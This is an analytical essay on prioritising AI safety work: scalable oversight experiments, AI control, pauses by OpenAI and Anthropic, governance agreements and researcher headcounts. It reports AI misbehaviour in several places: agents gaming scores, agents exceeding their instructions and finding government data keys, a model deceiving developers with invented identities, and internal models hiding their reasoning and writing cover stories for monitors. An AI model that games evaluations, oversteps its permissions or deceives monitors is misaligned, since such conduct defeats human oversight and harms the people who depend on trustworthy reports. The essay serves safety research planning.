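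Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training in a 2023 paper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

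When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it added only half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted, such as changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the correct label. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that weak-to-strong training is ready for use, and much stronger evidence that AI can do oversight research when the results can be scored. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good tests is becoming the main obstacle, ahead of proposing and trying out ideas.

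### How far oversight stretches

All these judges were only moderately weaker than the models they judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows. They had AI overseers play four games against AI opponents and rated both sides with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games for each loss. They then modelled a chain in which each trusted AI helps align a more capable one, which becomes the next overseer, and the whole chain fails if any step does.

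With a 400-point gap in general ability between the overseer and the AI, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% in finding sabotaged code and 9.4% in a simulated escape. The chances fell further with more capable systems. In the last three games the AI is trying to defeat its overseer, so those estimates are probably too pessimistic for a scenario without scheming. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But even a success rate of about 50% is a poor basis for handing over safety research.

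### Safety research as the task

Most oversight experiments use problems with known answers so that the results can be scored. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used a task without known answers. It asked experienced safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals, then tested whether AI models preferred the same ones. The researchers agreed with each other only an estimated 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and the team kept only the ratings given with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a large difference in score left 92 pairs, with 77% agreement.

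The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of those pairs, give or take about 10 points, and most models were close to chance. An overseer trained on such ratings would inherit much of the experts' disagreement. Because the benchmark measures agreement with the experts, a model that was right where they were wrong would lose points.

AI is much better at choosing experiments once somebody has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight tasks from AI development, including curating training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote the code in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI advice on the experiments, and the best human attempt at each task set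 the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores, regardless of the computing time spent, have doubled about every 15 months.

The tasks were easy to score, unlike most safety research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. None of the model's submissions that the researchers classified used a newly invented method, but neither did the experts' submissions.

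The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake luck for progress and honestly report it as a discovery. A developer can reduce this kind of slop without any debate or critic by requiring the model to repeat its experiments.

*TasteVal* does not test whether AI can pick problems worth solving. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *IdeaTaste*. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using only the literature up to 2025, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did far worse on concrete approaches. An excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly, so the test measures how well AI anticipates a field more than how well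 it could redirect one.

### The rivals in the same scenario

For the reverse check, what matters is how much of the research that people accept is sound. This depends on two things:

odds that an accepted result is sound = odds that any result is sound × (share of sound results accepted / share of unsound results accepted)

Judging outputs better improves the last factor, and training the AI better or choosing a better one improves the first. As an invented example, suppose an AI produces 100 results, 30 of them sound, and reviewers accept 80% of the sound results and 60% of the unsound ones. The table shows what several changes would do.

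| Change | Sound results accepted | Unsound results accepted | Sound share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 42 | 36% |
| A critic lowers acceptance of unsound results to 50% | 24 | 35 | 41% |
| Computer-checked proof settles a fifth of the results | 25 | 34 | 43% |
| A second, independent reviewer must also approve | 19 | 25 | 43% |
| Better training makes 50 of the 100 results sound | 40 | 30 | 57% |

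Most of the accepted research is still unsound even with the critic's 10-point improvement, which is at the top of the range that Elasky and colleagues measured. For nine in ten accepted results to be sound, reviewers would have to accept only about 4% of the unsound ones. Present oversight methods fall far short of that, so the alternatives are worth considering seriously.

**Computer-checked proof** is better than debate wherever it applies, because a program verifies every step and a bad argument fails however persuasive it is. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about answer keys in general, noting that a developer who had one would use it instead of an AI judge. The question can be hard to state, however. A proof that a training method produces honest models needs a mathematical definition of honesty, and people would still have to judge whether the definition is right. Carlsmith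 is optimistic about research that people can evaluate formally but considers formal methods less central to alignment than experiments. In the table, proof does slightly more than the critic if it covers a fifth of the work, but much less if it covers a twentieth.

**Tests on past research** help people decide which AI to trust. Clymer suggests withholding everything published after 2020 from an AI's training and checking how much of the next five years' alignment research it rediscovers. If one AI gets half its results right and another gets 30%, using the first helps far more than adding a critic to the second. A commenter objected that an AI may be able to tell original research from work that people know how to grade, and that hiding enough knowledge to prevent this might make it a much worse researcher. The objection is weaker in a scenario without scheming, but an AI that flatters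 its graders could still do worse work where nobody can check it. The tests also favour the kinds of research that people already recognise as good.

**Better training** would bring the largest improvement in the table, although that figure is invented. Clymer would reward AI for how well it updates on evidence and identifies what it doesn't know, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. He concedes that this fails if the AI is badly misaligned to begin with. But the AI isn't badly misaligned in the scenario where oversight research pays off, so his proposal is a strong rival to oversight there.

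Models' scores on honesty tests can already improve quickly. Anthropic reports that the agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues closed 85% of the gap between a small model's score on deception tests and a perfect score. Proposals from six safety researchers, who had only one try, closed 20% on average. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the overall safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic has also trained models to report behaviours they learned during fine-tuning.

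Honesty training addresses flattery and hidden doubts and helps reviewers by making the AI admit where its argument is weak, but it doesn't correct mistakes the AI hasn't noticed. Anthropic also hasn't tested whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 of the agents' transcripts, so people have to check even the research on honesty.

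**More time** helps if people use it for a second review, for repeating experiments or for waiting to see which results hold up. If they use it only to produce more, with the same AI and the same reviewers, twice as many months would double both the sound and the unsound results. By the table's numbers, an independent second review helps slightly more than the critic but loses some sound work. Reviewers trained in the same field often miss the same errors, though, so real second reviews would usually help less. Carlsmith thinks slowing capabilities remains extremely important even if people manage to automate alignment research. In this scenario, governance and oversight each make the other more useful.

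### What companies would do anyway

Carlsmith counts scalable oversight as both capabilities and safety research because companies have commercial reasons to solve much of the problem. Kenton and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, suggest using debate to train models to summarise long documents and do open-ended research, both of which have obvious commercial value. An outside researcher who builds a slightly better critic for code is probably doing work that a company would soon do anyway.

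When the work is finished matters as much as who does it. Suppose a critic would reduce risk by 1 point if it were ready throughout the 12 months in which AI does most safety research, and a company would otherwise have it ready four months in. An outsider who delivers it at the start adds four months of use, which is worth a third of a point. The outsider would reduce risk more by building a test of conceptual safety research that is worth 0.5 points and that no company would build.

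Such gaps are likely to persist. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. Carlsmith warns that AI tends to do well on tasks where somebody has done the tedious work of preparing data and tools, and companies have less reason to do that work for safety arguments than for programming. The tests in *TASTE* use only 92 pairs of proposals, which shows how little material exists.

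In the scenario that favours it, oversight research is a weak choice for a newcomer who plans to improve debate on mathematics or code, because companies will work on those problems and AI agents can already do much of the research whose results can be scored. It is a much better choice for someone who can test whether a critic improves people's judgement of safety research, particularly of arguments that no experiment can settle. If AI will take over most safety research within a year, that person should probably start with simple measures that are ready now, such as a single independent critique and compulsory repeats of experiments. With five years, they could also collect expert judgements and track which ones turn out to be right, which would give both the critics and the AI researchers something better to learn from.

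## What companies and governments have done with time and warnings

Companies and governments largely determine how long researchers have to work, and governance work tries to give researchers more time. Its payoff scenario is a world whose leaders are willing to slow AI development. In the second half of 2026, two leading American developers did slow down, though only for days or weeks at a time. Their decisions, and what governments did in the same months, give some idea of how close the world is to that scenario and what further governance work could add there.

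### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI has paused training of its most advanced models twice. The first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described the second pause, which came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case the agents found keys to Department of Education data. In another they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. They don't seem to have revealed anything secret.

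The September pause lasted only 11 days, with training resuming on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon's account dates the decision to pause to 25 September, which would make it six days. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had tightened security and cut off internet access in the meantime.

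Both pauses followed incidents that had become public, so they don't show whether a private warning would have been enough. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative, because OpenAI shelved the October release over its own test results, the day before its annual developer event. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what it was authorised to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

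OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 had a commercial cost. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) noted that users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that companies further behind had huge incentives to ignore safety concerns. He credited OpenAI for the decision, but thought it negligent to leave such decisions to any private company.

Requiring each new model only to match its predecessor can also set a low bar, because a single bad release lowers the standard for every model after it. AISI had just reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

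OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. So the company gave up a product for about a month and kept most of the underlying capability. Nobody can know whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have done serious harm in that month.

### Anthropic's six weeks

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay runs from November to January, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company will extend it if safety progress falls short. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models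 to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company has also paused general release of new frontier models.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. At that pace, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did a year ago.

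The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay has much less effect than this suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how far each measure would push back later milestones. Delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, largely because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The results for the waiting periods are larger:

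| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the second row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The pattern still makes sense, because a pretraining delay happens only once, while a waiting period recurs with each new model and holds back the use of AI to build better AI, which drives a fast takeoff.

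Two or three days is a fair estimate of the extra time the delay gives the whole field, but Anthropic wants the delay mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. If the next model is better aligned or harder to steal as a result, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

Amodei's 2025 case for interpretability described a careful developer using its lead to finish a scan for hidden aims. OpenAI used a real pause to cut off internet access, and Anthropic is using one to work on security and alignment. This is only weak evidence against interpretability, because a company with six weeks will choose work it can do in that time.

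Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another expected somebody to blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. A third pointed out that safety problems had cost OpenAI about as much time in the autumn. If so, Anthropic hasn't yet faced the hardest test of its willingness to wait, a rival pulling ahead. Investors didn't punish the company either, as its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

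### Models that stay inside the company

Holding back a release does little to reduce the danger a model poses while its developer uses it internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models reportedly hide their reasoning or write cover stories for the monitors.

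Some of the employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but the companies could still use a misaligned model to build its successor, which is where Greenblatt and Larsen think AI could do the most damage. Anthropic's spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. So a law that covered only commercial releases would miss a large part of the danger. Amodei's proposed risk assessments would also apply when a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally.

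Several employees at frontier companies anonymously told a journalist that their executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, which is a reason not to take the executives' stated willingness at face value. These employees may not be typical of the staff, since worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, could narrow this gap. In September Amodei gave the main reason for having them. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has since admitted staff from METR. It can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has also agreed to embedded assessors, and it can redact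 confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators could tell the public whether a pause is real, but they have no authority to order one.

### What governments have agreed to

In late September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company that breaks the agreement faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force.

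A few days earlier, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and to coordinate on safety. The White House also took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". After further talks in November, he said the two countries had agreed on joint guardrails, but he gave no details. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, though it might help in negotiating measures that would.

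Other efforts bind the two countries even less. Neither signed November's Paris Call, which includes requests for outside testing and shared warnings but no common limit on risk. Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a global framework within a year, but he can't make any country adopt one.

On Greenblatt's scale of political will, this puts the world somewhere between Plan D, where a small safety team has little or no extra time, and Plan C, where the leading company spends 2 to 9 months of its lead on safety. The companies have spent weeks of extra time on safety. Plan B needs an American government that wants to slow down, and the current one says it doesn't. That could change quickly. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) expects the balance of power in Washington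 to shift soon and finds that calls for new restrictions are growing.

### More will, or better use of it

If leaders do become willing, governance work will have achieved much of its aim. A newcomer could then choose among persuading leaders to go further, developing ways to verify an agreement, building evaluations that trigger action, and doing the safety research that the extra time is meant for.

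Advocates still have plenty to do if companies are only weakly willing to slow down. Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. By Lifland's medians, the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about 46 days more than the shorter one. A campaign that made the longer wait 10 percentage points more likely would gain 4 or 5 days on average, roughly twice the gain from the six-week pretraining delay.

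Advocates also disagree about what to ask for. Amodei thinks a general pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly if China is determined to race. They disagree mostly because they differ on how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risks that small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead.

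Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) supports much of what Amodei asks for but objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence at the same time. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that it also pushes them to go faster, and that even the best safety practices so far are woefully inadequate.

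Critics argue that more regulation would mainly help the companies asking for it. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. The worry is reasonable. If mandatory tests and embedded evaluators cost each company a hypothetical $20 million a year, Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion on the stock market, would hardly notice, but a startup with $100 million might have to give up. A waiting period could also stop a smaller company from overtaking the leaders.

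Some details don't fit that explanation very well. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with AI legislation to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Legislators could also limit the rules to the most capable models, which would spare most startups. Sacks's objection still matters to the reverse check, because badly designed rules could do harm in scenarios where AI is easy to align.

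**Verification** matters because a company that slows down alone can lower humanity's chances. One of StanislavKrym's readers imagined a careful company that gives humanity an 80% chance if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if a rival does. If a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance to 90%, a company that slows down gets 90% if its rivals follow and 60% if they don't. Slowing down is then better than building quickly only if the chance that they follow is above two thirds. Inspections that let companies see what their rivals are doing could raise that chance.

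Lifland's version of a pause is less risky because it is temporary. If a failed attempt uses up only part of the lead and leaves humanity with a 75% chance, trying is worthwhile when the chance that others follow is above one third. Verification would still help, but a government wouldn't have to wait for it before pausing.

Methods for verifying an agreement also affect which rules are practical. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power, at least in principle, but experts will dispute whether safety has kept up, given the present state of the science. Lifland still supports giving governments the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against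 their own.

**Evaluations** look best in the world as it is now, since a company has already shelved a major model over two test results. They are most useful when somebody has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerously misaligned, the tests catch half of those, and the developer acts on 80% of the alarms. Testing then stops 4 of the 10 dangerous models in every 100. If the developer acted on 90% of alarms, it would stop 4.5. To achieve the same at the 80% response rate, the tests would have to catch about 56% of dangerous models. Governance researchers can try to increase the response rate by getting companies to publish thresholds, or governments to enforce them.

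This depends on tests that a model can't recognise as tests. AISI noted that GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets it had said were real. If Mills's sources are right about cover stories, more capable models may soon pass tests they should fail. A fixed threshold would then be falsely reassuring unless researchers could detect when a model recognises a test.

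### When research beats governance

**Research** has the strongest claim when leaders will slow down only briefly, because it also uses the time people would have had anyway. Let B be the months available without a slowdown, T the extra months leaders would accept, h the chance that the slowdown holds, and r the percentage points of risk that a month of research removes. The expected reduction in risk is

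r × (B + hT)

Advocacy raises T, verification raises h and better research raises r. To use invented numbers, let B be 12 months, h 0.30 and r 0.50. A verification project raises h to 0.33. A research project of the same cost raises r to 0.51. Their value depends heavily on how long a slowdown leaders would accept:

| Slowdown on offer | Gain from verification (points) | Gain from research (points) |
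|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 10 months | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 years | 1.80 | 0.48 |

Research does over five times as much good as verification in a slowdown as short as Anthropic's, but verification does nearly four times as much good as research under a ten-year deal like the one in *AI 2040*. Research late in a long slowdown would probably remove less risk per month, so the bottom row exaggerates both gains. A company that slows down may also move its own staff into safety research, as OpenAI did, which leaves less for an outsider to add. The formula doesn't cover evaluations well, because much of their value comes from stopping a particular bad model.

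People have to choose a project before they know how long the slowdown will be. If it can only be six weeks or ten years, verification is the better choice for anyone who gives ten years more than about a 7% chance. The table that Charbel Raphael posted gave Plan A a 5% chance, which slightly favours research. At 10%, verification would be ahead by a quarter.

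## Surveys and headcounts of safety research

The choice between verification, interpretability and control also depends on how many people already work on each. If returns are logarithmic, someone who thinks an agenda has twice as many researchers as it does will estimate the value of adding one more at half its true level.

The relevant headcount is the number of people who will be working on the problem when the payoff scenario begins. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has been growing by 21% a year. At that rate, a workforce of 750 in 2026 would pass 4,000 by 2035, and an additional researcher would then contribute less than a fifth as much as one does now. Today's headcount is close enough to use for a scenario that begins in 2027.

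### Staff by agenda

The most detailed count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, published in December 2025 and covering the year to the end of November. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers collected more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, filtered out irrelevant ones with a language model, and went through the rest by hand. They sorted about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas, then asked 50 safety researchers to look over the parts they knew best.

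The reviewers call the work shallow because they spent only about two hours on each entry and specialise in almost none of the subjects. A reader commented on the forum version, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), that one entry gave apparently invented titles for three pieces of work. The staff estimates are also rough, and many span a factor of ten.

Many entries also have a "target case", the reviewers' best guess at how bad a model the agenda is meant to handle. Average-case work assumes the kind of model that training usually produces. Worst-case work assumes a model that may be trying to defeat its developers, and "pessimistic" falls in between.

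| Research area | Full-time staff | Target case |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 5–50 | Worst |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | Worst |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 | Average |
| Monitoring concepts inside a model | 50–100 | Pessimistic |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 10–100 | Average |
| Weak-to-strong training | 2–20 | Average |
| Debate | No estimate | Worst |
| Adjusting models after pretraining | Over 500 "in some sense" | Average |

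In the scenario where control pays off, its closest technical rivals are the other worst-case agendas. Reverse engineering has between 2 and 40 times as many people as control, so if the two were equally important, the next person would add 2 to 40 times as much by working on control as by working on reverse engineering. One could plausibly argue that reverse engineering is more than twice as important as control, but more than 40 times would be hard to defend.

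The target case covers only one feature of a payoff scenario and leaves out timelines and lead time. Target cases also differ between interpretability projects, so a single headcount for interpretability would combine work meant for different situations.

Adding up the entries doesn't work either, because the reviewers let the same person appear in several. The 14 kinds of interpretability add up to between about 380 and 930 people, while the field growth analysis found only about 600 people in all of technical safety. The closest heading to scalable oversight is "Make AI solve it", where the available estimates add up to between 20 and 80 people. That total leaves out debate, the best-known scalable oversight method.

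### Two totals for the same field

Harris, who proposed eight units of alignment work to one of control, estimated in 2026 that 5–6% of technical safety researchers work on control and 20–25% on alignment. The estimate uses two totals:

| Who counts | Total | Control | Alignment | Alignment researchers per control researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of established organisations and research groups | 750 | 40 (5.3%) | 180 (24%) | 4.5 |
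| The same, plus less established independent researchers, fellows and university groups | 1,500 | 100 (6.7%) | 300 (20%) | 3 |

About 70% of the people in either total work on something else, such as interpretability. By Harris's method, the next person does 1.8 times as much good in alignment as in control on the narrow count, and 2.7 times as much on the broad one. The narrow count suits a scenario that begins within a year, because students and fellows have little time to become productive. The broad count is better for a scenario in 2035, since many of them will be experienced researchers by then.

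Harris started from the field growth analysis, which lists 67 active technical organisations with 604 full-time staff, and adjusted the numbers by judgement. A year's growth would bring 604 to about 730, close to the narrow total. But the analysis's author estimated each organisation's staff by intuition, after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published work.

A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* noticed that it had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true current figure might also be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that some of the revision came from a simpler model of how organisations grow. A reader on another forum thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations. Any undercount probably affects some agendas more than others, because some kinds of work happen mostly inside companies, and this would distort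 comparisons between agendas.

The same analysis counts about 500 people in non-technical work, including governance and advocacy. In a review of neglected projects for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn data of three governance researchers for every advocate. If both kinds of work are equally important, the next advocate adds three times as much as the next researcher. Dickens also argues that short timelines favor advocacy, because somebody has to draft bills and talk to legislators now, while policy research works best when experts have 10 to 20 years to reach a consensus.

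He also prefers advocacy to technical research, mainly because he thinks technical research gets much more funding. He hasn't seriously tried to measure the difference. The gap in headcount is small, with 600 people in technical research and 500 in a group that includes many policy researchers as well as advocates.

### Safety staff inside companies

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI, and two or three are at xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which reports the count, objects that nobody has defined what the count measures.

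Arb Research's estimate of over 500 people adjusting models after pretraining is higher because it includes ordinary product work. These employees train models to follow instructions and behave well, which makes the models safer in some respects and easier to sell. If all 500 count as alignment researchers, there are at least 12 for each of Harris's 40 control researchers. This ratio is above eight to one, so by Harris's own method the next person should work on control.

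Whether they should count depends on the payoff scenario. Much of their work bears directly on the problem if the main danger is a model that flatters people or cheats carelessly, and in that case the field is crowded. But if the main danger is a model that schemes, ordinary training may only teach it to behave well when somebody is watching, in which case hardly any of the 500 would be working on the problem.

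Publications are easier to count than staff, but the counts are also imperfect. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify companies' research as safety, capabilities or other work, based on titles. DeepMind's titles came from an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's came from posts on their websites, so the companies' shares of safety research aren't directly comparable. A company may also publish little about some of its most useful safety work, such as the monitors it runs on its own models.

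### How experts rank the work

Headcounts show where people work but don't measure where they would do the most good. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers where that would be in *Expert Survey*, on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 people and got answers from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025, a response rate of 10.3% (they report 10.6%).

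The survey listed 105 areas of technical research and deliberately left out governance. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

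Of the 76 areas with enough ratings, the top one was predicting which new abilities appear as models grow, with a score of 21.25. Tests for dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, and tests for deception and scheming came third. The bottom three were all parts of deep learning theory, and the lowest, the analysis of how training finds its solutions, scored 4.67. The areas closest to the agendas compared here were spread across the ranking:

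| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| Analysis of features and circuits | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 7 |

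Respondents favored applied interpretability much more than the study of features and circuits. They also agreed closely about the applied work, while features and circuits drew the second-most disagreement in the survey. This fits the experiments, which gave newcomers more reason to work on specific monitoring problems than on a complete account of a network.

Control's rank means very little because only four people rated it. If one of them had rated its importance one point higher, control would have risen to about 9th, and one point lower would have put it at about 20th.

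Even a precise promise score wouldn't measure marginal value, because importance is rated for solving the whole problem and tractability for making measurable progress with $10 million. An area can score well on both if the money would bring clear progress on only a tiny part of a huge problem. The threshold for severe harm is also low enough that preventing a large industrial accident could score 5, the same as preventing an AI takeover.

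Respondents may also favour their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate areas they knew, hoping that any such bias would be similar across areas, but they couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. A field whose researchers grade generously could easily outrank a better field whose researchers are stricter.

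A July 2026 exercise came closer to assessing marginal value, but only for AI security. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts helped identify the most important and the most cost-effective work, and 14 people scored the options at a workshop. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* explains that the most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment methods and ways of responding to incidents, while the most important ones tended to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. A newcomer who looked only at importance would often pick something that one person can do little about.

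In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees to choose up to three of 14 types of work that most needed significantly more resources. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Only 15% of them chose technical safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, and advocacy aimed at companies ranked highest. Respondents may have thought technical research was already well supported rather than unimportant.

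The question also left unclear whether more for one cause meant less for another. One commenter guessed that some people had voted to expand everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget. He also complained that the invitations favoured one cluster of opinion, and that the organisers had promoted memos about people using AI to seize power, the risk that then got the strongest support. An organiser replied that attendees had voted for many of those memos themselves, and that many attendees had probably formed their views before the event.

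### Asking about one scenario

None of these surveys asked people to rank work assuming a particular scenario. The summit survey came nearest, because its organisers split the answers by respondents' timelines. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on addressing misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. But people with shorter timelines also tended to think the overall risk was higher. To find out how much the date itself matters, a survey would have to ask the same people how they would spend if AGI came early and if it came late.

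In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews, the interviewer asked people to imagine a world where the safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what the community had done. This question lets each person choose a world that suits their favourite agenda, and the usual argument for an agenda goes wrong in the same way.

Experts can answer questions about a fixed scenario. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had experts judge 24 risks both under business as usual and with pragmatic measures to reduce them. Even with those measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for five of the risks, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* puts the number of experts at 272. They rated risks, not research, but a survey of research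 could use the same design:

> Suppose that at the start of 2028 an American company has an AI that can do nearly all AI research. The company is six months ahead of its rivals and will spend that time on safety. The AI is scheming, but nobody knows this yet. No international agreement limits AI development. One more researcher, of average ability for whichever field they join, can start work today. In which field would they most reduce the chance of an AI takeover: interpretability, control, scalable oversight, other alignment research, or governance? Give that field 100 points. Score the others in proportion, so that a field where they would do half as much good gets 50.

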